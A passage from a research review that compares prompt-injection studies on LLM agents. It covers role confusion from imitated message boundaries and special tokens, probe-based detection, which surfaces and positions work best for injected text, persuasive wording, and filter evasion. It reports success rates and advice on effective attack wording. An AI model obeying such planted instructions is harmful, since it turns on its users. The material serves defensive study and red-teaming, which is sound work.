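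| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 28.6% | 29.7% |

The ratio ranks the models differently than ASR does. Claude Opus 5 had a lower ASR than Claude Sonnet 5, but it carried out few of these tasks for anyone, and injections imitating the user succeeded about as often as the user's own requests. (Its ratio of 103.6% is within the margin of error of 100%, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 follows injections more often than user requests.) Sonnet 5 carried out more of the attacker's tasks but distinguished more between the attacker and the user.

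Edelman and colleagues also built a set of 24 tasks, each of which can be either the user's or the attacker's, so most of the attacker's goals were things a user might well request, such as adding a meeting to the calendar. Some would still be harmful coming from an outsider. The ASR was between 98.5% and 100% for five models and 72.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. AgentDojo's lower rates are probably due largely to tasks that the models refuse or fail at regardless of who asks.

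The attacker in the table above had an advantage over one in the standard AgentDojo because Edelman and colleagues let the planted text contain any characters. AgentDojo normally writes tool output in YAML, a format for structured data, and escapes the text by replacing characters such as line breaks with codes. This makes it harder for planted text to look like a separate message. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test for two models with escaped text in YAML and in JSON, a similar format.

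| Model and format | Carried out for the user | Carried out after injection | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, YAML | 57.3% | 49.6% | 86.6% (76.7–95.9%) |
| GPT-5.4, JSON | 57.5% | 47.5% | 82.6% (74.6–90.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5, JSON | 32.7% | 27.3% | 83.6% (75.6–91.8%) |

The attack did not work on Opus 5 with YAML tool output, though Edelman and colleagues give no figure for it. The output format made a large difference to one model and almost none to the other. A developer could change an application's exposure to injection just by changing how its tools format their output. It is too early to recommend YAML, because the evidence is a failed attack on one model and a different imitation might have succeeded.

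### Content cues and structure cues

The planted text in these tests imitated both a user's phrasing and the boundaries between messages, so the results don't show which fooled the models. To separate the two effects, Edelman and colleagues asked models about a conversation instead of having them act in it. After the conversation, the user quoted a few words from it and asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result.

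The content test merged several real messages into one, with no boundaries between them, so a passage that sounds like a user could sit in the middle of a tool result. The structure test inserted fake boundaries and filled every message with random web text, so the wording gave no clue to the sender.

Models differed in which cue misled them. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by content but failed on imitated boundaries, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content than by boundaries. The two tests are only roughly comparable, because Edelman and colleagues tried several styles of imitated boundary on each model and kept the most effective, and because the results depended on the question's wording.

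If a model can use either cue, training it to ignore one may simply make it rely on the other. Edelman and colleagues tested this with a toy model of two layers, which learned to predict tokens in artificial conversations. Users and tools drew their tokens from different distributions, and the right reply depended on which of them had just spoken. Training had three stages:

- Pretraining used mostly unmarked text, with 10% of the conversations marked by ordinary tokens in the place of boundaries.
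- Instruction tuning used only conversations with real special tokens.
- Adversarial training added messages whose content came from the wrong role's distribution, while the correct reply still followed the true role.

After instruction tuning, attacks with misleading content worked on the model, but attacks with only imitated boundaries did not. Attacks that combined the two worked both before and after adversarial training. After adversarial training, the model resisted misleading content alone but became vulnerable to imitated boundaries alone. The role of η would predict this change. The adversarial examples trained the model to rely more on structure, but none contained an imitated boundary, so the model did not learn from them to distinguish real boundaries from imitated ones.

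Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, behaved similarly. Before further training, it gave the wrong answer to every question about either kind of misleading text. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy on new examples of that kind to 100%, but its accuracy stayed at 0% on imitations of its own message boundaries and reached only 36% on other imitated boundaries. Training against imitated boundaries raised its accuracy on those to 100% but left its accuracy on misleading content at 0%. These figures come from questions about who said what, so they don't directly measure how often the retrained model would follow an injected instruction. They do suggest that a developer who trains against only one kind of imitation should not expect protection from the other.

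### Whether imitation needs real special tokens

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) had already shown that injected instructions succeed more often when they are formatted to look like messages in the target model's own template. Over six open models, this formatting raised the average ASR from 5.2% to 32.1% on three of AgentDojo's environments, and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. When an invented conversation in the same format led up to the request, the ASR on InjecAgent reached 52.3%.

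The averages include large differences between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 went from 0% to 57.3%, while Grok-2 went only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's small increase to its template, which has only a light separator between messages, so an imitation of it looks less like a change of speaker.

The imitation also has to resemble the target model's own template. Llama 4 followed the plain injection in 50.1% of InjecAgent cases, but followed injections in another model's format in only 14.0% to 40.5%. The copy doesn't have to be exact, though. Imitating Qwen3's format raised the average attack success rate on InjecAgent from 4.4% to 29.6% for GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose templates are unpublished.

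These experiments leave open what the model actually received. If the server's tokenizer converts the imitated marker into the real special token, the outsider has produced a genuine boundary. If the tokenizer splits the marker into ordinary tokens, the model has only a resemblance to go on. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared the two directly. (This is Yan Zhan, not the Zhan who led the work on InjecAgent.)

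For each InjecAgent case, the model received exactly the same characters in both encodings. Splitting a marker makes the input longer, so harmless words elsewhere in the version with real special tokens were split to add the same number of tokens. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for cases in which the attacker wants a harmful action, with 400 cases per model. The last column shows the ASR for an injection that writes the role names as plain words.

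| Model | Real special tokens | Same text in ordinary tokens | Plain role names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

For three of the models, the attack's success depended mostly on the real tokens. Using ordinary tokens instead lowered the ASR against these models by 39 to 66 percentage points when data theft was counted as well. With Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, the imitation in ordinary tokens did worse than plain role names. Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a difference of only 8 points for harmful actions and almost none for data theft.

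Qwen3-8B seems to infer from the text that a new message has begun. When Zhan and colleagues prevented it from reasoning before it acted, the ASR with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the ASR with real tokens rose slightly. They suggest that a real marker appears in training only where a new message starts, so the model learns to treat the token itself as a signal, without reasoning.

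Deng and colleagues (2026) had earlier found that splitting the markers made no difference to Qwen3-8B. The probability that the model would call the attacker's tool moved only from 100.00% to 99.99%. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers the same way, the attack success rate fell by 54 percentage points. They think the earlier measure started too close to its maximum to show much change, and their own data show almost no effect on Qwen3-8B when they use that measure.

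A developer who runs an open model can have special tokens encoded as ordinary text, but this is only a partial defence. Some ordinary tokens have internal representations close to those of the special ones, and an attacker who searched for such substitutes achieved an attack success rate within 2 to 12 percentage points of the rate without the defence. The usual software option for splitting special tokens also misses some of them. Zhan and colleagues examined the tokenizer settings of 400 popular chat models and found that in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations, the option leaves the markers around tool calls and tool output intact.

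Edelman and colleagues cite these results but dispute how far they extend. In their attacks, the imitated markers reach the model as ordinary tokens, yet most models they tested followed the imitated user nearly as often as the real one. They think the attack works without real special tokens if the attacker carries it out properly.

Differences between the studies could account for much of this. Zhan and colleagues tested older open models and inserted one fixed block of text for each model. Edelman and colleagues tested mostly newer commercial models, and their planted text continued a whole conversation, imitating replies as well as markers. Nobody outside the companies can check how a hosted model encodes its input, so some uncertainty remains about the commercial models. That uncertainty doesn't apply to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that also failed to recognise imitated boundaries. Real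 special tokens can therefore make an imitation far more effective, but several models follow imitations that lack them.

Experiments without any attacker also show that a message's role is one cue among several. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting but harmless instructions, such as different ways to capitalise a field name. In one comparison, the operator's instruction came first, either in a real system message or in a user message where a line of text identified it as the operator's policy. The wording was the same in both. In tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed the instruction less often when it was in the real system message than in the labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. A trained hierarchy should produce the opposite result. The study shows that a plain statement of who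 is speaking can influence a model at least as much as the role the template assigns. It covers only open models and ordinary conflicts, so it doesn't measure vulnerability to injection.

### Detecting role confusion

An application knows the true role of each message because it built the sequence, so it can detect role confusion if it can find out which role the model assigns to each one. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a quoted passage. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B attributed part of the tool output to another sender in every injected conversation and in no clean one. But when the planted text also included instructions for answering such questions, the detection rate fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

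Edelman and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's internal state, so the check doesn't depend on what the model answers. They trained it on whole conversations of random tokens, with real special tokens between the messages, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single passages. They taught the probe to distinguish tool output from everything else. The application flags a tool output if the probe gives any token in it a high enough score for being something else. Because the application uses the highest score rather than the average, an attacker can't hide the injected instruction in a large amount of harmless text.

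The probe detected more than 99% of the injections with no false alarms on either model. It did better than probes trained on real injections and better than the best of more than 100 probes built like those of Ye and colleagues. The test counted only injections that had succeeded at least once in eight runs, which is reasonable because the others did no harm.

The probe raised no false alarms on the test's 2,156 clean conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, enough to matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would detect text written specifically to evade it. And the probe can only detect text that the model mistakes for another role, so it would miss a sentence in an email that the model recognises as part of the email but obeys anyway.

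### Blending in and sounding like the user

That last case is close to Fogel and Lisichkin's "format awareness", the idea that an injected instruction should look as though it belongs in its document. Research on role confusion suggests almost the opposite, that the instruction should read as though the document had ended and the user had started writing. In the email example, a stranger could blend in by adding one more sentence addressed to the recipient, but to sound like the user they would have to write what the recipient would type to the assistant, which looks out of place in an email.

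The closest evidence is an experiment in which Ye and colleagues put one command into 212 frames. The frames that scored highest as user text stated who was speaking and had nothing to do with the subject of the web page. This supports imitating the user, but it doesn't show that blending in with the page fails, because Ye and colleagues chose the pages at random and did not vary how well a frame suited its page.

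The two properties may help the attacker at different points. Imitated boundaries make the model more likely to act, but filters can easily recognise them. When Chang and colleagues tested two commercial or publicly available detectors of injected text, an invented conversation in plain text succeeded more often than the same conversation with imitated boundaries, even though the boundaries were a clear advantage without a detector. An instruction that blends into its document is also less likely to alarm a person who reads the page.

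The relative importance of the two properties probably depends on whether the user has given the document authority. Howard's hidden sixth problem looked like part of a quiz the user wanted answered, so making it sound like the user would not have helped. If the user wants only a summary, an outsider has more reason to imitate someone with authority.

An attacker can also write text that both fits its surroundings and imitates part of a conversation. The gradual attack by Chen and colleagues began with the article's subject and then continued as an invented conversation. In Edelman and colleagues' JSON test, the planted text had to remain valid inside a data field while it imitated a new message.

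An experimenter could measure how much each property contributes by writing the same request in four versions, one for each combination of the two properties, and placing them in the same documents. A role probe could then show whether blending in works by a different mechanism. If it does, the blended version would raise the ASR while the model still represented the text as tool output.

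## Where the injected text sits and how it is worded

An outsider who plants an instruction chooses where to put it and how to word it. "Where" can mean three things. In the email example, the stranger could choose the surface, either an email or a calendar invitation. Within the email, the request could come at the top or the bottom. The assistant could also read the request early or late in its work, depending on when it opens the email. Fogel and Lisichkin claim that the beginning and end of a prompt work best, but they don't separate these meanings, and experimental results differ for each.

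### Which surface carries the text

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, kept the injected text fixed and varied its location. They built three testbeds, each with ten user tasks long enough that an agent has to consult many sources. The coding tasks combine two to five problems from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The tool-use tasks combine six to eight tasks from AgentDojo. The workflow tasks use GitHub, Slack, the wiki software Confluence and the issue tracker Jira. Together, the testbeds have 24 attacker goals and 36 surfaces where text can be injected (19 in coding, 13 in tool use and 4 in workflow). They placed the text at the start, middle or end of a surface and used scripts to check whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

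Guo and colleagues mainly report conditional attack success rates, which count only the trials where the exact injected text appeared in the material the agent retrieved. Their central finding, which they call the "trust region effect", is that agents follow the same instruction more often when it appears in some parts of their environment than in others. The name describes only behaviour, and they acknowledge that they did not measure anything like trust inside the models.

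The effect is clearest in the coding testbed for GPT-5.4, which followed the injected text 2.6 times as often in a README file (which introduces a project) or a TODO file (which lists outstanding work) as in a code or data file. The table shows the conditional ASR for six of the seven attacker goals. The last two rows are for comparison, since an outsider can't normally write in the user's request and can write a tool's description only by supplying the tool.

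| Location of the text | List all files | Write code open to SQL injection | Copy the system's account file | Write a biased selection function | Add a destructive command shortcut | Delete the account file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TODO | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
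| End of the user's request | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 66% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Nearly all of the advantage of documentation files comes from the first two goals, for which the average is 71% in documentation and 22% in code and data files. For the other goals, including the seventh (fetching a web page and following the instructions on it), both averages are between 2% and 3%. GPT-5.4 was willing to do most of these things when the text was in the user's request, so refusal of the tasks themselves doesn't fully explain the low rates in files. Documentation may work better for the first two goals because listing files and adding a database function resemble ordinary coding chores, so a request for them in a README raises little suspicion. If so, the type of file matters most when the request also fits the task.

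The design of the coding tasks may have added to the effect. Every user request began by telling the agent to get familiar with the project and skim its files, including any documentation. This directed the agent to the README and gave that file some authority. The README and TODO also belonged to the whole project, while each code or data file belonged to one problem. Guo and colleagues tested whether file length could explain the differences and found only a weak, non-significant trend towards lower rates in longer files (ρ = −0.34, p = 0.22). But that test used only the 15 files from the original repositories, which appears to leave out the README and TODO.

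In the workflow testbed, GPT-5.4 seldom followed the injected text on any surface. It did so most often when the text asked it to spread a phishing notice, with rates of 23% from a GitHub comment, 17% from a Slack message, 9% from a Confluence page and 0% from a Jira ticket. For tool use, Guo and colleagues report rates by surface for GPT-4o, an older model that follows injections much more often. It followed injections in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of attacker goal, compared with 19% to 36% for email. The only email in the test was a fake notification from Facebook, so the lower rate may not hold for email in general. An injection in a different email, such as one from a colleague, might have succeeded much more often.

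In an experiment on a copy of LinkedIn, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between parts of a single site. Their paper, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents that operate a browser and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site. In the LinkedIn experiment, the user asked whether a job candidate could legally work in the EU. One version of the request told the agent to look in the "About" section of the candidate's profile, and the other did not specify a section. The results combine data from three open models.

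| Location of the text | User named the About section | User named no section |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the main feed | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's post in the main feed | 7% | 9% |
| Recommendation on the profile | 20% | 29% |
| About section | 59% | 52% |

These attack success rates include runs in which the agent never read the injected text, which could explain some of the differences. This is less likely to explain the difference between the two profile sections, because an agent on the candidate's page would normally receive both together. The user also expected to find the answer in the About section, so an agent has a good reason to take its contents seriously. Naming the section in the request made little difference, perhaps because the agents would have looked there anyway.

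### Differences between agents

Guo and colleagues ran the same text on eight agents. The table shows the conditional ASR over all surfaces.

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
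| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

The model mattered more than the surface where the injected text appeared. Injections succeed so rarely overall against GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models that moving the text could hardly change the outcome.

The best place for an attacker to put an injection also varied between models. In tool use, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to cloud documents and calendar entries. In coding, documentation files worked best on GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6. Gemini opened code and data files in 77% to 88% of its runs, and the README and TODO in fewer than 5%. It often complied when it did read those two files, but it opened them so rarely that an injection there would usually have failed.

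The wording may have weakened the attack against some of the models. Guo and colleagues' printed template addresses the model as GPT-4. If they left that name in for every agent, Claude and Gemini were addressed by the wrong name. Debenedetti and colleagues found that using a wrong model name cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 45.8% to 23.7%. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Claude and Gemini, since the name would have been wrong for both, but it makes the figures less reliable as a general ranking.

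Even a capable model can't easily predict which surface will work. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose a surface for the injected text in each case, and compared its choices with a fixed ranking of surfaces by past success rate. With one attempt in the tool-use testbed, attacks that followed the ranking succeeded in 53% of cases, and those that followed GPT-5.4's choices succeeded in 42%. GPT-5.4 did better in the workflow testbed for some numbers of attempts, and the two were about equal in coding. Judging whether a surface looks trustworthy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring success rates, including when explaining past attacks.

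### Ignored, refused or attempted

In the tool-use testbed, some attacks failed even though the agent had read the injected instruction. Guo and colleagues sorted these failures by whether the agent openly refused the instruction, tried to carry it out and made a mistake, or did nothing about it.

| What the agent did | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the instruction | 81.3% | 66.8% |
| Refused it openly | 0.7% | 33.2% |
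| Attempted it but failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

We can use these figures to estimate the last two factors in the equation for a successful injection. GPT-4o completed the attacker's goal in 43.6% of the trials in which it read the text, and tried but failed in about another 10% (18% of the remaining 56.4%). It therefore acted on the text about 54% of the time and completed the goal in about 81% of those cases. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 0.3% of trials and never made a failed attempt, so its low ASR came from rarely acting on the text, not from lack of skill.

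Guo and colleagues conclude that unsuccessful injections fail more often because the agent ignores them than because a safety mechanism rejects them. Their data don't establish that safety mechanisms play the smaller role, because safety training can also make a model ignore an injection. Wallace and colleagues, for example, trained their model to answer as though the planted text were absent. Other ignored injections may be cases of what Rashidi calls incidental bypass, in which the model merely treats the instruction as irrelevant. The output doesn't show which of the two happened.

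Open refusals have a practical advantage over silence because the user learns that someone has tampered with a source. GPT-5.4 gave such a warning in about a third of its failures, and GPT-4o almost never did.

### Where in the document the text appears

Guo and colleagues found that the conditional attack success rate (ASR) was highest in all three testbeds when the injected text came at the end of a surface, but the size of the difference varied.

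| Testbed and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

In tool use, injections at the end succeeded more often than those at the start, by 11.7 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the testbed has 120 combinations of user task and attacker goal, with several injection surfaces for each task. In coding, success rates barely differed by position. The two testbeds used different models, so the contrast could come from the model, the kind of document or both. Guo and colleagues suggest that text at the end is more effective because it is closer to the agent's next action, but these figures can't test that claim about attention.

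Earlier work by Debenedetti and colleagues agrees with this result. They divided the position of the injection's last token by the length of the tool output, so values run from near 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. Injections near the end succeeded most often against GPT-4o, up to 70% on average. This evidence is weaker than Guo and colleagues' because AgentDojo's injection slots are fixed. An injection near the end of a tool output may also be in a different kind of document from one near the beginning, so the effects of position and document type are mixed. Debenedetti and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes influence the position, for example when a tool sorts its results by date or alphabetically.

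*LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, also found higher success rates in the middle and at the end than at the front. The difference was largest for code review, where the ASR rose from 53% at the front to 87% at the end. Changes to the document's layout and style had only a small effect on email summaries and code review.

Injections at the beginning of a document had the lowest success rate in Guo and colleagues' workflow and tool-use testbeds and in *LongPIBench*. Only the coding testbed matched Fogel and Lisichkin's prediction that both ends would beat the middle, and there the beginning led the middle by just 1.5 points. None of these results supports the claim that the beginning is a good place for an injection. The evidence that injections work better at the end is much stronger, though the advantage may be small for some models.

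The beginning of the whole prompt is a separate case because outsiders' documents never appear there. Tool descriptions usually appear near the beginning, and GPT-5.4 followed injected text in a tool description almost every time for most goals. But it also followed the same text at the end of the user's request. Both places normally contain text from someone with authority over the agent, so authority is a simpler explanation for these high rates than position.

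### When the agent reads the text

The order in which an agent reads its sources could also explain some of the differences between surfaces. If it always reads Slack before Jira, a difference between them might come from timing. Guo and colleagues tested this on one workflow task with four surfaces. They rewrote the request to produce all 24 possible reading orders and tried every combination of surface, attacker goal and position, in 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4.

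| Injected surface was read | Conditional ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

There is no steady trend. In the same runs, the ASR was 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira. Guo and colleagues conclude that the surface matters more than the reading order. That is probably true for Slack versus Jira, but the other intervals overlap heavily. With rates this low, the test could also miss a change of nearly a factor of two in ASR due to reading order.

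This finding differs from Rashidi's mostly because the two studies measured success differently. Rashidi's ASR fell from 60% to 0% as the injection moved to later tool outputs, but it included trials in which the agent finished before reaching the injected text, and these accounted for most of the decline. Guo and colleagues counted only injected text that the agent had read, and their requests told it to visit all four surfaces. A late position can therefore protect a user whose agent stops early, but there is little evidence that it makes an agent more resistant to what it reads.

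Rashidi's conditional ASR also fell at later depths, but on very few trials. Guo and colleagues tested a different model on a task where it rarely followed the injected text at all, so their results don't rule out a similar proportional decline. Timing might still affect how often a more compliant model follows the text.

*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots and found no consistent effect of when the agent sees the injected text. It compared text in the agent's first screenshot, such as the first email in an inbox, with text that appears later, such as the last email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones. Attacks on both models often succeeded in either position, so neither position offers much protection by itself.

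The length of the whole task had a clearer effect than reading order in Guo and colleagues' experiments. In coding, the conditional ASR was 23.8% for single problems, 12.2% for combinations of two or three and 10.7% for combinations of four or five. Guo and colleagues don't establish why. The injected text is a larger part of what the agent reads in a short task, but the three groups also contain different problems, which could explain the difference too. Benchmarks with short tasks may therefore overstate the risk to agents doing long ones, at least for injected text that wasn't written for long tasks.

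### The order of several sources

Some applications give a model many sources at once, and an attacker who controls one of them may not know where it will appear. For example, an online shop that summarises customer reviews might put a planted review anywhere in the list. To study this situation, Reachal Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, planted one source among 100 product reviews, 6 news articles or 10 Wikipedia passages, shuffled the order 50 times, and averaged the ASR over those orders. The table shows averages for seven open models.

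| Attack | Reviews | News articles | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack from Open-Prompt-Injection | 5.9% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| Neural Exec | 7.1% | 36.5% | 20.5% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| ObliInjection, prepared for one fixed order | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| ObliInjection, prepared for many orders | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

Software optimised the wording of every attack except the combined one. Wang and colleagues attribute the combined attack's poor results to its design, which assumes that the injected text comes last. They say the attack's influence drops sharply when clean sources follow the injected text.

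That explanation is only partly convincing. With news articles, the combined attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time against Qwen3-4B. A given article comes last in only about one in six orderings, so the attack must often have worked from other positions. With reviews, it succeeded 15.6% of the time against the same model, even though the planted review was one of 100 and so almost never came last. The amount of clean text probably matters too, since the planted review is a very small share of the prompt.

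The last two rows of the table show how much preparing for different orders helps. A text optimised for one order still succeeded in 85% to 91% of trials when Wang and colleagues shuffled the sources. Preparing for many orders added 8 to 13 percentage points. The gap between ObliInjection and the ordinary attacks was much larger, so most of the improvement came from stronger optimisation.

Random order is still a fair test for ordinary attacks, and it gives much lower success rates than a benchmark that always puts the injected text last. But a developer can't rely on shuffling the sources as a defence. Labelling each review with a marker also had little effect on ObliInjection, whose average ASR remained 96.3%. The attack is less of a threat to a model whose internals the attacker can't see. When Wang and colleagues prepared the text on five open models, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 24.0%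 of trials. The success rate reached 95.2% only after they used probabilities from about 120,000 queries to GPT-4o's API.

### Authority and clarity in the wording

The choice of words can matter as much as the choice of place. Of the four AgentDojo wordings that Debenedetti and colleagues compared on GPT-4o, the three weak ones (with ASRs of 3.7% to 5.7%) were a short note in the style of a to-do item, a plain command to disregard earlier instructions, and a more emphatic version of that command. The wording that reached 57.7% claimed to be a message from the user, addressed the model by name, and asked it to do something extra before it continued with the original task. (That figure may be too high. The same wording scored 47.7% in the main experiment, and the paper says that choosing the best of the four for each case adds another 10 points, which fits the lower number.)

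Three of these texts are commands, and two are very forceful, so a commanding tone alone wasn't enough. The successful text was also written as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions, and it didn't include an instruction to abandon the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test these features separately, apart from the names.

The test of names supports the idea that the claimed source matters. The ASR was 45.8% when the injected text referred only to "the user" and "the model", and 47.7% when it named both correctly, a difference within the margin of error. A wrong name for the user lowered the ASR to 23.2%, and a wrong name for the model had about the same effect. AgentDojo's system prompt tells the model the user's name, so a wrong one contradicts the injected text's claim about its author. An attacker who doesn't know the user's name would therefore do much better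 to omit it than to use a wrong one.

Korgul and colleagues compared seven methods of persuasion taken from research on people, such as claims of authority, appeals to what others have done and promises of something in return. They combined each with five ways of manipulating a language model and tested all the combinations equally often on six models, for a total of 3,780 runs. The paper reports each method's share of the successful attacks, from which the ASRs follow:

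| Persuasion method | ASR |
|---|---|
| Social proof (others have done it) | 31.9% |
| Consistency with earlier commitments | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | 24.8% |
| Scarcity | 24.1% |
| Authority | 24.1% |
| Liking | 20.9% |
| Unity (belonging to the same group) | 18.3% |

Authority was no better than average, although it worked especially well on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each method appears in only five templates, so the small differences may depend on the particular texts. Among the ways of manipulating the model, telling it to override its instructions had the lowest ASR, at 14.6%, compared with about 30% for the three best. The plain override commands in AgentDojo also did badly.

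Some indirect evidence suggests that clarity helps an injection succeed. In a controlled comparison on a copy of Gmail, Korgul and colleagues presented the requested click as either a button or a link. The button had an attack success rate of 46% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B and 66% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 6% to 9% for the link. The button may have worked better because it presents one obvious action, but it may also look more like a normal part of the site than a link in a block of text does.

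Injections also succeeded more often when their wording was more specific. Korgul and colleagues changed at most 20% of the injected text so that it mentioned the user's task, for example by referring to the details of a calendar event instead of unspecified "content". Successes in 210 trials rose from 7 to 39 for the calendar and from 14 to 35 for a food delivery site. They caution against generalising from such a small test. The change made the request more specific and more relevant, so the results can't show whether clarity or task fit was responsible.

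The number of demands affects whether the agent finishes the attacker's goal, as AgentDojo's two-part hotel goal showed. But *LongPIBench* combined three attacker goals in a single text and found that such attacks could still be effective. It is unclear whether extra demands also make a model less likely to start on the attacker's goal, because these experiments mainly record what it finished.

### Wording that gets past a filter

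Some rankings of wording measure whether a filter detects the injected text, not whether the model obeys it. For *AttackEval*, Jackson Wang (2026) wrote 25 attack texts in each of ten categories and ran them against filters of increasing strength. *AttackEval* counts an attack as successful if the filter lets the text through to the model, so every category has an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% when there is no filter. Under the strictest filter, 76% of disguised or encoded texts passed, as did 48% of those with flattery or promised rewards, 44% of emotional appeals, 24% of direct commands to override instructions, and 12% of texts that gave the model a new persona.

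These figures relate to P(read), the probability that the text reaches the model. They suggest that ordinary-sounding language is harder to filter than a blunt command, but they don't show that a model is more likely to obey it. Each category has 25 texts, so a single text changes the rate by 4 percentage points.

Wang calculated the paper's highest figure, 97.6% for disguised text combined with an emotional appeal, from the rates for each method alone and did not measure it directly. The formula assumes the two methods work independently, then adds a bonus for complementary methods. Without the bonus, it gives 86.6%. The methods might also interfere with each other, since an encoded appeal no longer reads as ordinary language. Only a test of the combined texts could show whether they do.

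### When a better place doesn't help

Guo and colleagues also separated the effects of placement and wording on GPT-4o. They first put a fixed template at the end of a random surface, then moved it to the surface where attacks had succeeded most often in earlier trials, and finally replaced it with text written by a trained attacking model.

| Wording and surface | New attacker goals | New user tasks |
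|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, random surface | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Fixed template, best-ranked surface | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Learned wording, best-ranked surface | 62.7% | 81.8% |

For user tasks that the attacking model had not seen, using the better surface raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, while the learned wording raised it by only 5. For new attacker goals, the better surface added 9 points and the wording added 28. The two tests covered only 24 and 30 combinations of task and goal, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but both surface and wording made a difference on GPT-4o.

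Better placement did not help the standard templates against GPT-5.4. Guo and colleagues tested three of them on 30 combinations from the tool-use testbed, first at the end of the best-ranked surface and then in the places their trained attacker had chosen. All three scored 0% in both placements, even though the agent received the text every time. The rankings and the attacker's choices came from trials on GPT-4o, so GPT-5.4 may have different weak points. However, the fixed text succeeded only 0.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 across all surfaces and positions in this testbed, so there was probably no good placement.

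Changing the wording of the injected text worked where changing its location had not. The attacker's learned text succeeded in 33.3% of the same 30 cases, although Guo and colleagues had trained the attacker only on GPT-4o. Their published example imitates the start of a user message, presents the attacker's goal as a preliminary step, and then repeats the user's own tasks. It resembles the imitated conversations that cause role confusion, and it doesn't depend on finding a place that the agent already treats as reliable.

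GPT-5.4 also doesn't resist familiar wording in every setting. Guo and colleagues say they used identical injected text in all their placement measurements, yet GPT-5.4 followed it in 0.3% of tool-use trials and in 86% of trials where a README contained a request for a list of files. AgentDojo's tasks and attack templates have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained later models on them or on similar examples. The coding tasks were new combinations with different attacker goals, some of them close to ordinary work. A 0% attack success rate for a well-known template may therefore mean that the model has learned to ignore it in a familiar kind of task, while the same text can still succeed in a project's documentation.

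## Whether attention explains which instructions are followed

Guo and colleagues' explanation of why injected text succeeds at the end of a document and Fogel and Lisichkin's idea of salience both involve attention, but neither group measured it. Anyone running an openly available model can read its attention weights, which the model computes each time it processes a prompt. Several groups have compared the weights for injections that a model followed with those for injections it ignored. One group also changed the weights to test whether the model's behavior changed.

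### Measuring attention to a passage

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. Each head assigns its own weights to the tokens. Most studies of injection look at the weights from the last input token, because the model predicts the first token of its response from that position. Within each head, those weights add up to 1.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, add up the weights on a passage and then average the sums over a chosen set of heads:

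A(S) = (1/|H|) Σ a(l, h, i), summed over every head (l, h) in H and every token i in S

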